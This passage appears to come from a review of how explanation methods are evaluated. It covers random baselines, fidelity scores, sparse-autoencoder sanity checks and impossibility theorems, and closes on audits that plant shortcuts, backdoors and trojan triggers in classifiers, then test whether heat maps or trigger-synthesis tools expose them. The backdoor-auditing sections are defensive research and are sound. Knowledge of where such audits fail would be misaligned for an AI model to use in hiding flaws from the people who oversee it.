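Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the effect of retraining on a small artificial problem. Each example consisted of 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the answer. They deleted the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had deleted all 12 useless numbers.

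On the photographs, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random deletion. Averaging a method's maps over several noisy copies of the image, a popular way to clean them up, did not help and took 15 times the computation. Only two variants clearly beat random deletion, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

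The result weakened confidence in heat maps, but it is seriously limited because the score comes from retrained networks, not the network that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that accuracy may not fall if other pixels carry the same information. This second problem is serious for a hospital tag, since Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most other parts of the X-ray. If researchers delete the tag and retrain, the new network can use the edge of the frame instead, so its accuracy would hardly change even if the original network relied completely on the tag.

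Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that benchmark scores often improved when they processed finished heat maps without using the network or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the network. In three sets of images, blurrier maps tended to score better, and the same pattern appeared in a later variant of the benchmark. A method can therefore rise in the ranking because its maps are smooth.

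### Predictors built from explanations

An explanation that describes how a model uses its inputs should contain enough information to rebuild the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four methods for tabular data this way. Partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE) give a curve for each feature, which shows how the prediction changes with that feature. SHAP divides each single prediction among the features, and LIME fits a simple linear model around each example. Selbæk and Hammer smoothed the results of SHAP and LIME into curves as well, then built a predictor by adding up the curves:

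g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

Only the constant a in this predictor is fitted to the model, so a flexible learner cannot make up for a poor explanation. The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that g reproduces on new data. A perfect copy scores 1, a predictor that always gives the model's average output scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

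They used two random nulls. One shuffles the values along each curve, which keeps the size of every effect but attaches it to the wrong feature value. The other replaces each curve with noise of the same amplitude. These are the averages over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model:

| Method | Intact | Values shuffled | Random noise | Fall when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 | 1.357 |
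| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 | 1.454 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 | 1.215 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 | 0.758 |

All four methods pass easily, but the size of the fall in score is misleading. LIME's score falls least because its local models shrink every effect towards zero, which makes its curves nearly flat. If the shuffled curves are unrelated to the model's output, R² is about −Var(g)/Var(f), where Var(g) is the variance of the explanation's predictions and Var(f) is the variance of the model's output. Halving every effect makes this score a quarter as negative. Shuffling therefore lowers the score much less for an explanation with small effects than for one with large effects, whichever was more accurate to begin with. Selbæk and Hammer advise reporting the intact score and the fall separately.

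They also ran a control without any explanation. They smoothed the model's predictions into one curve per feature, using the same procedure as for SHAP and LIME, and fitted a coefficient to each curve. This reached an R² of 0.781. With fitted coefficients, PDP reached 0.805, ALE 0.806 and SHAP 0.823, while LIME's 0.762 was lower than the control. SHAP thus added about 0.04 to what anyone could learn by plotting the model's output against each feature, though it seems to add more than 1.2 when compared only with the shuffled null.

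Some fidelity scores do not depend on the explanation. For example, a score might measure how well the average of similar examples' SHAP totals predicts the model's output for a new example. The SHAP values for an example always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so Selbæk and Hammer point out that invented values with the same totals would give exactly the same predictions. Scoring a random explanation with the same totals reveals the problem, because the score is identical.

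The same approach can test the scores. Selbæk and Hammer degraded explanations by known amounts and recorded how often each of six scores rated the intact version higher. Their own score did so 96.7% of the time, close to the 98.0% for an established score called faithfulness correlation. Infidelity, a common score that compares predicted and actual changes after small disturbances, handled added noise reasonably well but rated the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 34.7% of the time. Two scores that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features rated the damaged versions higher about two times in three, since noise tends to inflate a few features at random. The test may favour scores that use curves, because the damage was to curves, but a fidelity score still should not rate a shuffled explanation above the intact one.

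### Autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder contains tens of thousands of features, so it is less obvious what a random version should look like. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built one by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest as usual.

They first ran a test on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional activity by adding up features from a list of 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on this activity, each with exactly 3,200 features and the correct number active. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the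 most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43%.

Making all the features equally common did not help the three weaker designs. They still reproduced about 67% of the variance, but one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a design has found the true features.

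The artificial features were independent of one another, which real ones are not, and TopK lost its advantage on real language models. There, nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used the random versions as a reference. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the model's activity. They trained three baselines:

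- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the threshold for activity and the decoder.

They compared the frozen autoencoders with fully trained ones on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. For interpretability, they scored automatic descriptions of the features, much as Heap and colleagues did. Fully trained features scored 0.90 and the frozen baseline 0.87. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept from other examples, and measured how well it classified new ones. The trained version scored 0.72 and the best frozen one 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing.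 For editing, they swapped feature values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The trained version scored 0.72 and the best frozen one 0.73.

These pairs do not all involve the same baseline. The results for one design on the middle layer of Gemma show the differences:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
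|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained autoencoder on probing but did badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure, so requiring good results on several measures at once gives somewhat better evidence than the headline pairs of scores do.

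Significance tests in an appendix suggest that "match" is too strong. They cover 30 comparisons for each measure (two designs, three model layers and five frozen variants), with three random seeds per comparison. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Some probing margins were not trivial, such as 0.813 for one trained autoencoder on a later layer of Gemma against 0.736 for its best frozen counterpart. However, one of the 21 probing wins was against a baseline whose training had failed completely, leaving it at chance. Against the soft-frozen decoder alone, the trained version was significantly better in two of six comparisons on probing and in none on editing, although three seeds are too few to detect small differences.

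The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it can point quite strongly towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start will almost never bring an arbitrary feature within the permitted range, but this only rules out a direction that matches the feature exactly. Their stricter setting, a similarity of 0.95, reduces the learned component to about 0.31. Editing scores fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing scores from 0.659 to 0.637, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the decoder's freedom to move away from its starting values.

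In each baseline, training still shapes part of the autoencoder, which can compensate for the random part. High baseline scores therefore do not show that the features of a fully trained autoencoder are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not the method. But someone who finds a "deception feature" with a probing score of 0.72 should compare it with the baseline score of 0.69 rather than with chance, 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds, and examining the gap between their scores on each measure separately.

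### Detectors of flaws in source code

Even a perfect fidelity score means only that the explanation matches the model. If the model is wrong, a faithful explanation will lead its user to the wrong place. Models that detect vulnerabilities in source code are a clear example. These vulnerabilities are security flaws in the code the model reads, not in the model itself. Their location is usually known from the lines that trigger the flaw or the lines programmers changed to fix it. Most detectors judge a whole function or section of code, and programmers hope an explanation will direct them to the faulty lines.

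In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten explanation methods on seven such detectors. Besides fidelity, they measured the share of triggering lines and of fixing lines that each explanation covered. On the detector IVDetect, the popular method GNNExplainer had fidelity scores of 74 to 92% but covered 7 to 64% of the triggering lines and 18 to 66% of the fixing lines. None of the ten methods located flaws reliably, even when their fidelity was high.

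Coverage also needs a random control. An explanation that highlights half the lines in a function at random will cover, on average, half the faulty ones, so 64% coverage could be excellent or mediocre depending on how many lines the method highlights.

High fidelity with low coverage has two possible causes. The fidelity score may be too generous, as the deletion scores above can be, or the explanation may be right and the detector may in fact use lines unrelated to the flaw. Cheng and colleagues found signs of both. When they made edits unrelated to any flaw, predictions flipped in all seven detectors, though to varying degrees. When they repaired some of the faulty code by hand, the detectors still flagged a large share of it as faulty, but gave fewer false alarms on versions with the original programmers' fixes. This suggests that the detectors had learned what typical fixes look like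 rather than what makes code unsafe.

So the poor coverage partly reflects a weakness in the detectors themselves, which this report counts as a vulnerability. The explanation could give someone auditing the detector useful evidence of that weakness, but it would waste the time of a programmer who trusted it to find the bug, and the fidelity score is the same in both cases.

*Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) examined newer detectors based on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The study added up the relevance of the words and symbols in each line and rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. Its measure, detection alignment, is based on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the total number of distinct items in them. Here the sets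 are the relevant lines and the faulty lines, except that a line can partly belong to a set, in proportion to its relevance. The value is high only when the explanation highlights the faulty lines and little else, so highlighting the whole function does not help.

The study computed relevance from the model's raw attention scores, from integrated gradients, and from a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Lines without a flaw consistently influenced the predictions. In one example, the detector correctly flagged a function whose flaw was on line 4, but lines 3 and 5 drove the prediction. A programmer sent to lines 3 and 5 would probably notice line 4, so a poor match with the flawed lines can understate how useful an explanation is in practice. The mismatch is more worrying as evidence that the detector depends on the wrong lines. Using several explanation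 methods makes it less likely that the mismatch is an artefact of one of them, but only edits to the code can confirm that dependence.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Mathematical limits exist on what anyone can infer from some attribution methods' scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output on some reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their users generally regard this as a strength.

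The cause of the problem is visible in a model f with a single feature, a reference input of 0 and an actual input of 5. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(5) − f(0), regardless of the model's output at any other input. Two models that agree at 0 and at 5 therefore get the same score, even if one is rising at 5 and the other is falling. A user cannot tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

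Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds for any class of models flexible enough to include such pairs, which covers neural networks of reasonable size. They treat the user's question, such as whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a watermark, as a hypothesis test and consider the worst case over all the models that fit each answer. In that case, no rule based on the attribution alone can have a sensitivity above its false alarm rate, so a positive report has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 and provides no supporting evidence.

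The theorem concerns a worst case that may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested randomly drawn polynomial models and eight standard datasets, and found failures there too. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where most attribution methods give the right answer, or to the plain gradient, which correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature. Users who know something about the model beyond its attribution scores may also do better than guessing.

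*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, using a proof checked by computer in Lean. When features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A single ranking that orders every pair of features therefore cannot be faithful to all of these models. If the hospital tag and the edge of the frame carry the same information, a finding that one network relies more on the tag may not hold for another network trained on the same data.

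Neither result prevents a direct test. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. In their experiments, this simple approach could outperform more complex attribution methods. For example, one can test whether a pneumonia network is sensitive to the brightness of the tag by changing the brightness and checking whether the network's output changes.

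## Planted flaws and clean reference models

A user who already suspects the hospital tag can change it and run the model again. People use explanation methods for the harder task of finding weaknesses that nobody has thought of. Testing whether a method can do this requires models with known weaknesses, so researchers plant a flaw in some models, train others without it, and run the method on both. The null hypothesis is that the method reports the flaw just as often in the models that lack it. Because these clean models have learned the task, researchers can use them to measure the false alarm rate, which they cannot do with networks that have random weights.

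Most of the studies that developed this design date from 2021 to 2023 and used image classifiers. Newer ones apply it to X-rays and sound recordings, and others plant hidden behaviours in language models.

### Building the two groups

The full design has four steps:

1. Plant the flaw, usually by adding a cue such as a tag to the training images of one class.
2. Confirm that the resulting models rely on the cue.
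3. Train clean models with the same architecture and procedure, and confirm that they do not rely on it.
4. Run the explanation method on both groups and count the reports in each.

The second step is necessary because models do not learn every cue that researchers plant. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading correlations in training data for audio classifiers, and the classifiers learned only four of them as shortcuts. A method that reports nothing for the fifth is correct, but researchers who skipped this step would count the result as a miss.

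A model that classifies accurately from the cue alone may still use other features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an earlier benchmark of dog and bird images in which the background always matched the animal. Its creators had found that a network could classify the images from the background alone, so they treated the background as the only correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same images could also classify them from the animal alone. A heat map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right, although the benchmark would have marked it wrong.

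They solve this by assigning each image's label with a coin flip and adding the cue only to images with a positive label. The animal then carries no information about the label, so a network that scores well above 50% on new images must be using the cue. If they instead keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).

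Researchers can also test whether a classifier relies on a cue by editing that cue. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid, on data with ten strengths of association between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. An image generator then changed the view in each test image. As the association grew stronger, the AUC on the edited images fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more gradually. The study also flipped, slightly shifted and recoloured the originals without changing the view. This control separates reliance on the view from general sensitivity to altered images.

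Researchers can train the clean networks on data without the cue or on data where the cue appears equally often in every class. The second option matches the flawed networks more closely, because a network may learn to recognise a cue without using it to choose a label. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment included both kinds of clean network.

A low false alarm rate is weak evidence if only a few clean models were tested. The audio study reports no false alarms on models without a shortcut. But if a method flags none of ten clean models, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because a method with that rate would flag none of the ten about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Sensitivity depends on what counts as a hit. The audio method clearly described three of the four learned shortcuts, but for the fourth it reported a continuous sound when the planted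 cue was wind.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The best-known study of this kind is *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022). They imagined an engineer who receives a network without knowing that it diagnoses arthritis from a hospital tag. The study used X-rays of knees, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which the network sorts into five stages of growth. Each flawed network learned to associate one class with either a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

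To measure reliance, they took images that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue and counted how many switched to that class:

spurious score = Pr(network predicts the class with the cue | it predicts another class without the cue)

Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as flawed. Clean networks had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The team trained five networks for each condition, with different random seeds.

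With two kinds of network and two kinds of image, there are four cases to examine:

| | Image with the cue | Image without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed network | Does the explanation point to the cue? | Does the explanation look unusual? |
| Clean network | Does the explanation point to the cue anyway? | What does a normal explanation look like? |

Adebayo and colleagues built three measures from these cases. The known-signal measure compares the flawed network's heat map, for an image with the cue, with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The cause-for-concern measure compares maps from the flawed and clean networks for an image without the cue. If these maps are very similar, an engineer who doesn't know about the cue can't detect the flaw from them. The false alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for an image with the cue, and a variant compares the clean network's map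 with the ideal one. If either pair is similar, the engineer may think the clean network is flawed.

For heat maps, all three measures use the structural similarity index. The paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the similarities to the ideal map for images with a tag:

| Method | Hands, flawed network | Hands, clean network | Dogs, flawed network | Dogs, clean network |
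|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. All four methods' maps highlight the tag for flawed networks, but they also highlight it for clean ones, so the columns for flawed networks are misleading on their own. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the clean network, which did not use the tag, than for the flawed one. On the hand X-rays, the two networks' scores differ by 0.09 to 0.21, which is large compared with the standard errors, so averaging over many images would separate the networks. An engineer with only one network and a few maps could not make this comparison.

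The evidence on unknown cues is weaker than the paper suggests. For images without the tag, maps from flawed and clean networks had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag, but by their own scale, the three lower scores mean the maps differed considerably. The flaw might have caused this difference, or it might appear between any two networks with different random seeds. None of the three measures compares two clean networks, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the scores.

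Blur was much harder to detect. Even on images with a blurred background, the similarity between the flawed networks' maps and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35, so an engineer who suspected blur could still miss it.

They also tested two methods that do not produce heat maps. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as the wrist or the hospital tag. When the user tested for the tag and stripes, TCAV detected reliance on them, with no sign of false alarms on clean networks. It failed for blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, the scores for flawed and clean networks did not differ significantly.

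The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image had a tag, the flawed network's most influential training images tended to have tags too, so an engineer who thought to use a tagged image would get a clue to the flaw. This method is commonly summarized by the share of influential images that belong to the same class as the test image. That score was better for the flawed network because images of one class shared the tag, so an engineer relying on it would be misled into favoring the flawed network.

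### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned a randomly chosen group that the network might rely on misleading cues and told the others nothing. In the control condition, participants saw only the network's predictions. The median ratings were:

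| Explanation | No warning, clean | No warning, flawed | Warning, clean | Warning, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that people without a warning never clearly rejected the flawed network, and that people with a warning clearly rejected it only when they used TCAV. Counting only clear rejections is fair if the goal is to keep a flawed network out of a hospital, since someone who gives a rating of 3 has not refused the network.

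The ratings suggest that the explanations had some effect. Without a warning, all three methods lowered the median rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the clean network's median stayed at 4, so participants seem to have responded to something specific to the flawed network. Influential training images lowered the rating of both networks, which looks more like general distrust. Testing only the flawed network would not have revealed this difference between the methods.

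A difference of one point could also be noise. Participants who received a warning but no explanation gave the flawed network a higher median than the clean one.

### A classifier that reads the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed the conclusion about unknown cues. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether it came from a flawed or a clean network. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

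The approach has a basis in information theory. If the classifier sees equally many explanations of each kind, its lowest possible average loss is

loss = 1 − D

where the loss is the cross-entropy in bits and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely reach this minimum, so the team reports accuracy.

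They first tried the score on invented explanations. In a toy task with a striped cue, an ideal heat map highlighted the stripe for flawed networks and the shape for clean ones, while a random heat map showed only noise. The classifier scored 0.823 with the ideal maps and 0.512 with the random ones. Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal measure gave 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the random ones, and their cause-for-concern measure gave 0.991 and 0.996. A user who saw only those two measures would not know that the random maps contained no information.

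The real methods all beat 0.5. Their average accuracies varied with the cue, which was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image:

| Method | Flat shapes | Rendered 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Surprisingly, on the 3D shapes, the classifier recognised flawed networks with at least 98% accuracy even from heat maps of images that had no cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. People could see no obvious difference in the maps. Training on the cue had apparently changed how the networks handled unrelated images.

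The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations can contain information about a flaw, while the user study shows that people make little use of it. An auditor would struggle to copy the classifier because it was trained on 140 networks already labelled as flawed or clean for the same cue. The cue was unknown only in the sense that some test images lacked it. To show that the explanations themselves are useful, the classifier would need to outperform one given only the networks' ordinary outputs.

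Accuracy also combines the two rates that an auditor needs to know separately. With equal numbers of explanations from flawed and clean networks,

accuracy = (sensitivity + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

A classifier with an accuracy of 0.8 might catch 80% of flawed cases and wrongly flag 20% of clean ones, or it might catch 60% of flawed cases and flag no clean ones. Its positive reports would be far more convincing in the second case.

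### Comparing a network with twelve clean ones

Adebayo and colleagues' measures did not show how much explanations differ between clean networks. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built this comparison into their score. They trained 12 reference networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks had the same architecture and settings and differed only in their random seeds. For a suspect network and a given image, the anomaly score is

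A = (average of d(z, zᵢ) over the 12 references) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of references)

where z is the suspect network's explanation, zᵢ is that of reference network i, and d measures how different two pictures look. A score near 1 means that the suspect differs from the references about as much as they differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary test images and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference network.

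They tested 24 unusual networks. Ten had training that changed their behaviour on most images, for example because it added heavy noise to every picture. All five explanation methods flagged at least nine of these, but for most of them a drop in ordinary test accuracy would have revealed the difference anyway. The other 14 looked almost normal in standard tests, apart from one that had learned to rely completely on a printed cue. The methods flagged far fewer of these:

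| Method | Backdoors (6) | Printed class number as cue (4) | Trained on blurred faces (1) | Class missing from training (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures are artificial images that exaggerate what one layer of the network responds to in a photograph.

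The detection rule can also raise false alarms. As in the test with random networks, if the suspect is actually a thirteenth clean network and the 13 scores are interchangeable, it has the highest score one time in 13, or about 7.7% of the time. This rate is calculated, not measured, and the true rate may be higher. If the references' scores follow the formula as written, each reference network is also compared with itself, at a distance of zero. This lowers the references' average score to 11/12, while a new clean network would average about 1. Scoring each of the 13 networks against the other 12 would remove the difference.

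Some of the successes in the table are no better than chance under this rule. At a false alarm rate of one in 13, the chance of flagging at least one of six clean networks is about 38%, and for four it is about 27%. These figures assume the networks are independent, which is only roughly true because they share the same references. One detection out of six backdoors, or one out of four printed cues, is therefore very weak evidence that a method can detect such flaws.

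The results also depend on how the study measures the difference between pictures. The measure relies on a second neural network, and Denain and Steinhardt repeated the analysis with two alternatives. They describe the results as robust, and the broad pattern holds, but the number of backdoored networks that Guided Backpropagation detected fell from four to one with one alternative and rose to five with the other.

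A separate test asked whether the anomaly score was higher on images that a flawed network handles differently, such as those with a backdoor's trigger. For every backdoor, all four attribution methods separated 40 images with the trigger from 40 ordinary ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.94. Integrated gradients had flagged only one of these six networks on ordinary photographs. Caricatures flagged all six from ordinary photographs, but in most layers they barely distinguished images with the trigger from images without it. A heat map thus seems to expose a backdoor mainly when the trigger is already in the image, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that users need to know what to look for.

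Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so they treat failures as strong evidence against a method and successes as weak evidence for it. Real networks differ in more than their random seeds, and half of the backdoors involved altering 30 to 50% of the training images. A high anomaly score doesn't mean a network is vulnerable, because some of the networks the methods flagged most reliably had received adversarial training, which makes networks harder to fool.

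Newer work still compares several models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by attribution and correlates the rankings across three models. The method does not require anyone to mark the suspicious region in advance.

### Credit inside the planted region

When researchers plant a cue, they know exactly where it is, so they can measure how much of a heat map falls on it. Zhou and colleagues used the share of the total attribution inside the region R that the cue can affect:

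share(R) = (sum of |s| inside R) / (sum of |s| over the whole image)

where s is a pixel's attribution score. If a region covers 31% of the image, a random map gives it about 31% of the attribution. A correct map should give it nearly all, because the coin-flip labels leave the network nothing else to use. R includes places where a cue could have appeared but did not, since a network can also base its answer on the absence of a watermark.

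Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. For these networks, SHAP was the most successful method, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. The first version of the paper, from 2021, gives separate figures for some of the cues. SHAP placed 82% of its attribution in 31% of the image for watermarks, but only 47% in 36% of the image for blurring. The blurring result is not far above chance, although these networks depended almost completely on the blur.

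They also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have relied more on the cue, so the share should have risen too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

The same approach works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned the task with more than 97% accuracy. Its attention weights determined how much each word contributed to its summary of the review, and many researchers have read such weights as explanations. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

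In a more demanding version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, while those in the first half were chosen independently of it. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones 12.6%, although each group made up about 4% of the words. Attention was therefore no higher on the informative articles than on the matched uninformative ones, but comparing the informative articles only with all words would make attention appear to identify them.

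In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used an edge detector as the baseline instead of a random map, which is easy to beat on images. They planted trojans (backdoors) in two image networks. The triggers for the attribution test were small patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, with blurred borders so that the networks would not learn to look for sharp edges. They then correlated the maps from 16 attribution methods with the true position of the patch in 100 images.

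Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Because occlusion covers small regions, it suits a flaw in a small patch, but Casper and colleagues note that it does poorly on very small or large features and on sets of features that work together.

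### Reconstructing an unseen trigger

All these heat maps were made from images that contained the cue, but an auditor looking for a backdoor usually has no such image. Feature synthesis tools try to construct the trigger from scratch by searching for images that push the network towards a particular answer.

Casper and colleagues tested nine of these tools, two of them new, on 12 trojans. Four of the triggers were patches, four were styles, such as redrawing the whole image in a jellybean texture, and four were real objects that happened to be in a photograph, such as a fork. After training, the network labelled many photographs of forks as cicadas. Its accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

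For each trojan, a tool produced 100 images and the team kept the ten that best achieved the tool's objective. Participants looked at these and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each of ten groups of 100 people saw the output of one tool or of all nine together. The average success rates were:

| Tool | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Visualising internal neurons or the output neuron, Fourier version | 12% for each |
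| TABOR, a tool for recovering triggers | 18% |
| Visualising internal neurons, pattern-network version | 24% |
| Adversarial patches | 30% |
| Visualising the output neuron, pattern-network version | 37% |
| SNAFUE, which selects natural images (new) | 39% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, trained generator (new) | 42% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, original version | 47% |
| All nine tools together | 49% |

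The robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator to make patches that fool the network and still look like recognisable things.

How easily participants found a trojan depended more on the kind of trigger it had than on how reliably it worked. With the original version of that tool, 98% of participants identified the fork, but only 1% identified a jaguar-skin style. With all nine tools together, the success rate averaged 81% for natural objects, 58% for patches and about 8% for styles. The rate for styles is below chance, so the images probably led people towards wrong options. Natural objects were nevertheless the weakest triggers, producing the planted error in only 31 to 43% of test images, compared with 82 to 100% for styles.

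Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP did much worse than people overall, and the tools ranked differently. The tool that worked best for people came last, with CLIP's confidence in the right answer averaging 6%, while one that had left people at chance came first with 21%.

### Natural flaws and missing clean models

Planted flaws are probably stronger than most natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks with a spurious score above 0.85 or below 0.1, which excludes networks that rely partly on a cue. Natural shortcuts may often fall between these thresholds. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, for example, lost accuracy at a new hospital but still performed far better than chance. An explanation method's sensitivity at the extremes is weak evidence of how well it detects such partial reliance.

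Varying the strength of the cue would help researchers find the level of reliance at which an explanation method begins to detect it. In a design that allows this, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) placed a coloured patch on the dog pictures in a training set, at 17 percentages from 0 to 100%, and trained a small network on each version. It then added the patch to pictures of ships to see how many each network would label as dogs. The network at 0% serves as the clean control.

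Planted flaws are also simpler than natural ones. They usually involve one cue, one class and a known place in the image, whereas Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals could use most of the X-ray. It is often reasonable to infer that a method that misses strong, simple flaws will also miss natural ones, but the trojan results weaken this inference because the weakest triggers were the easiest to recognise. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool.

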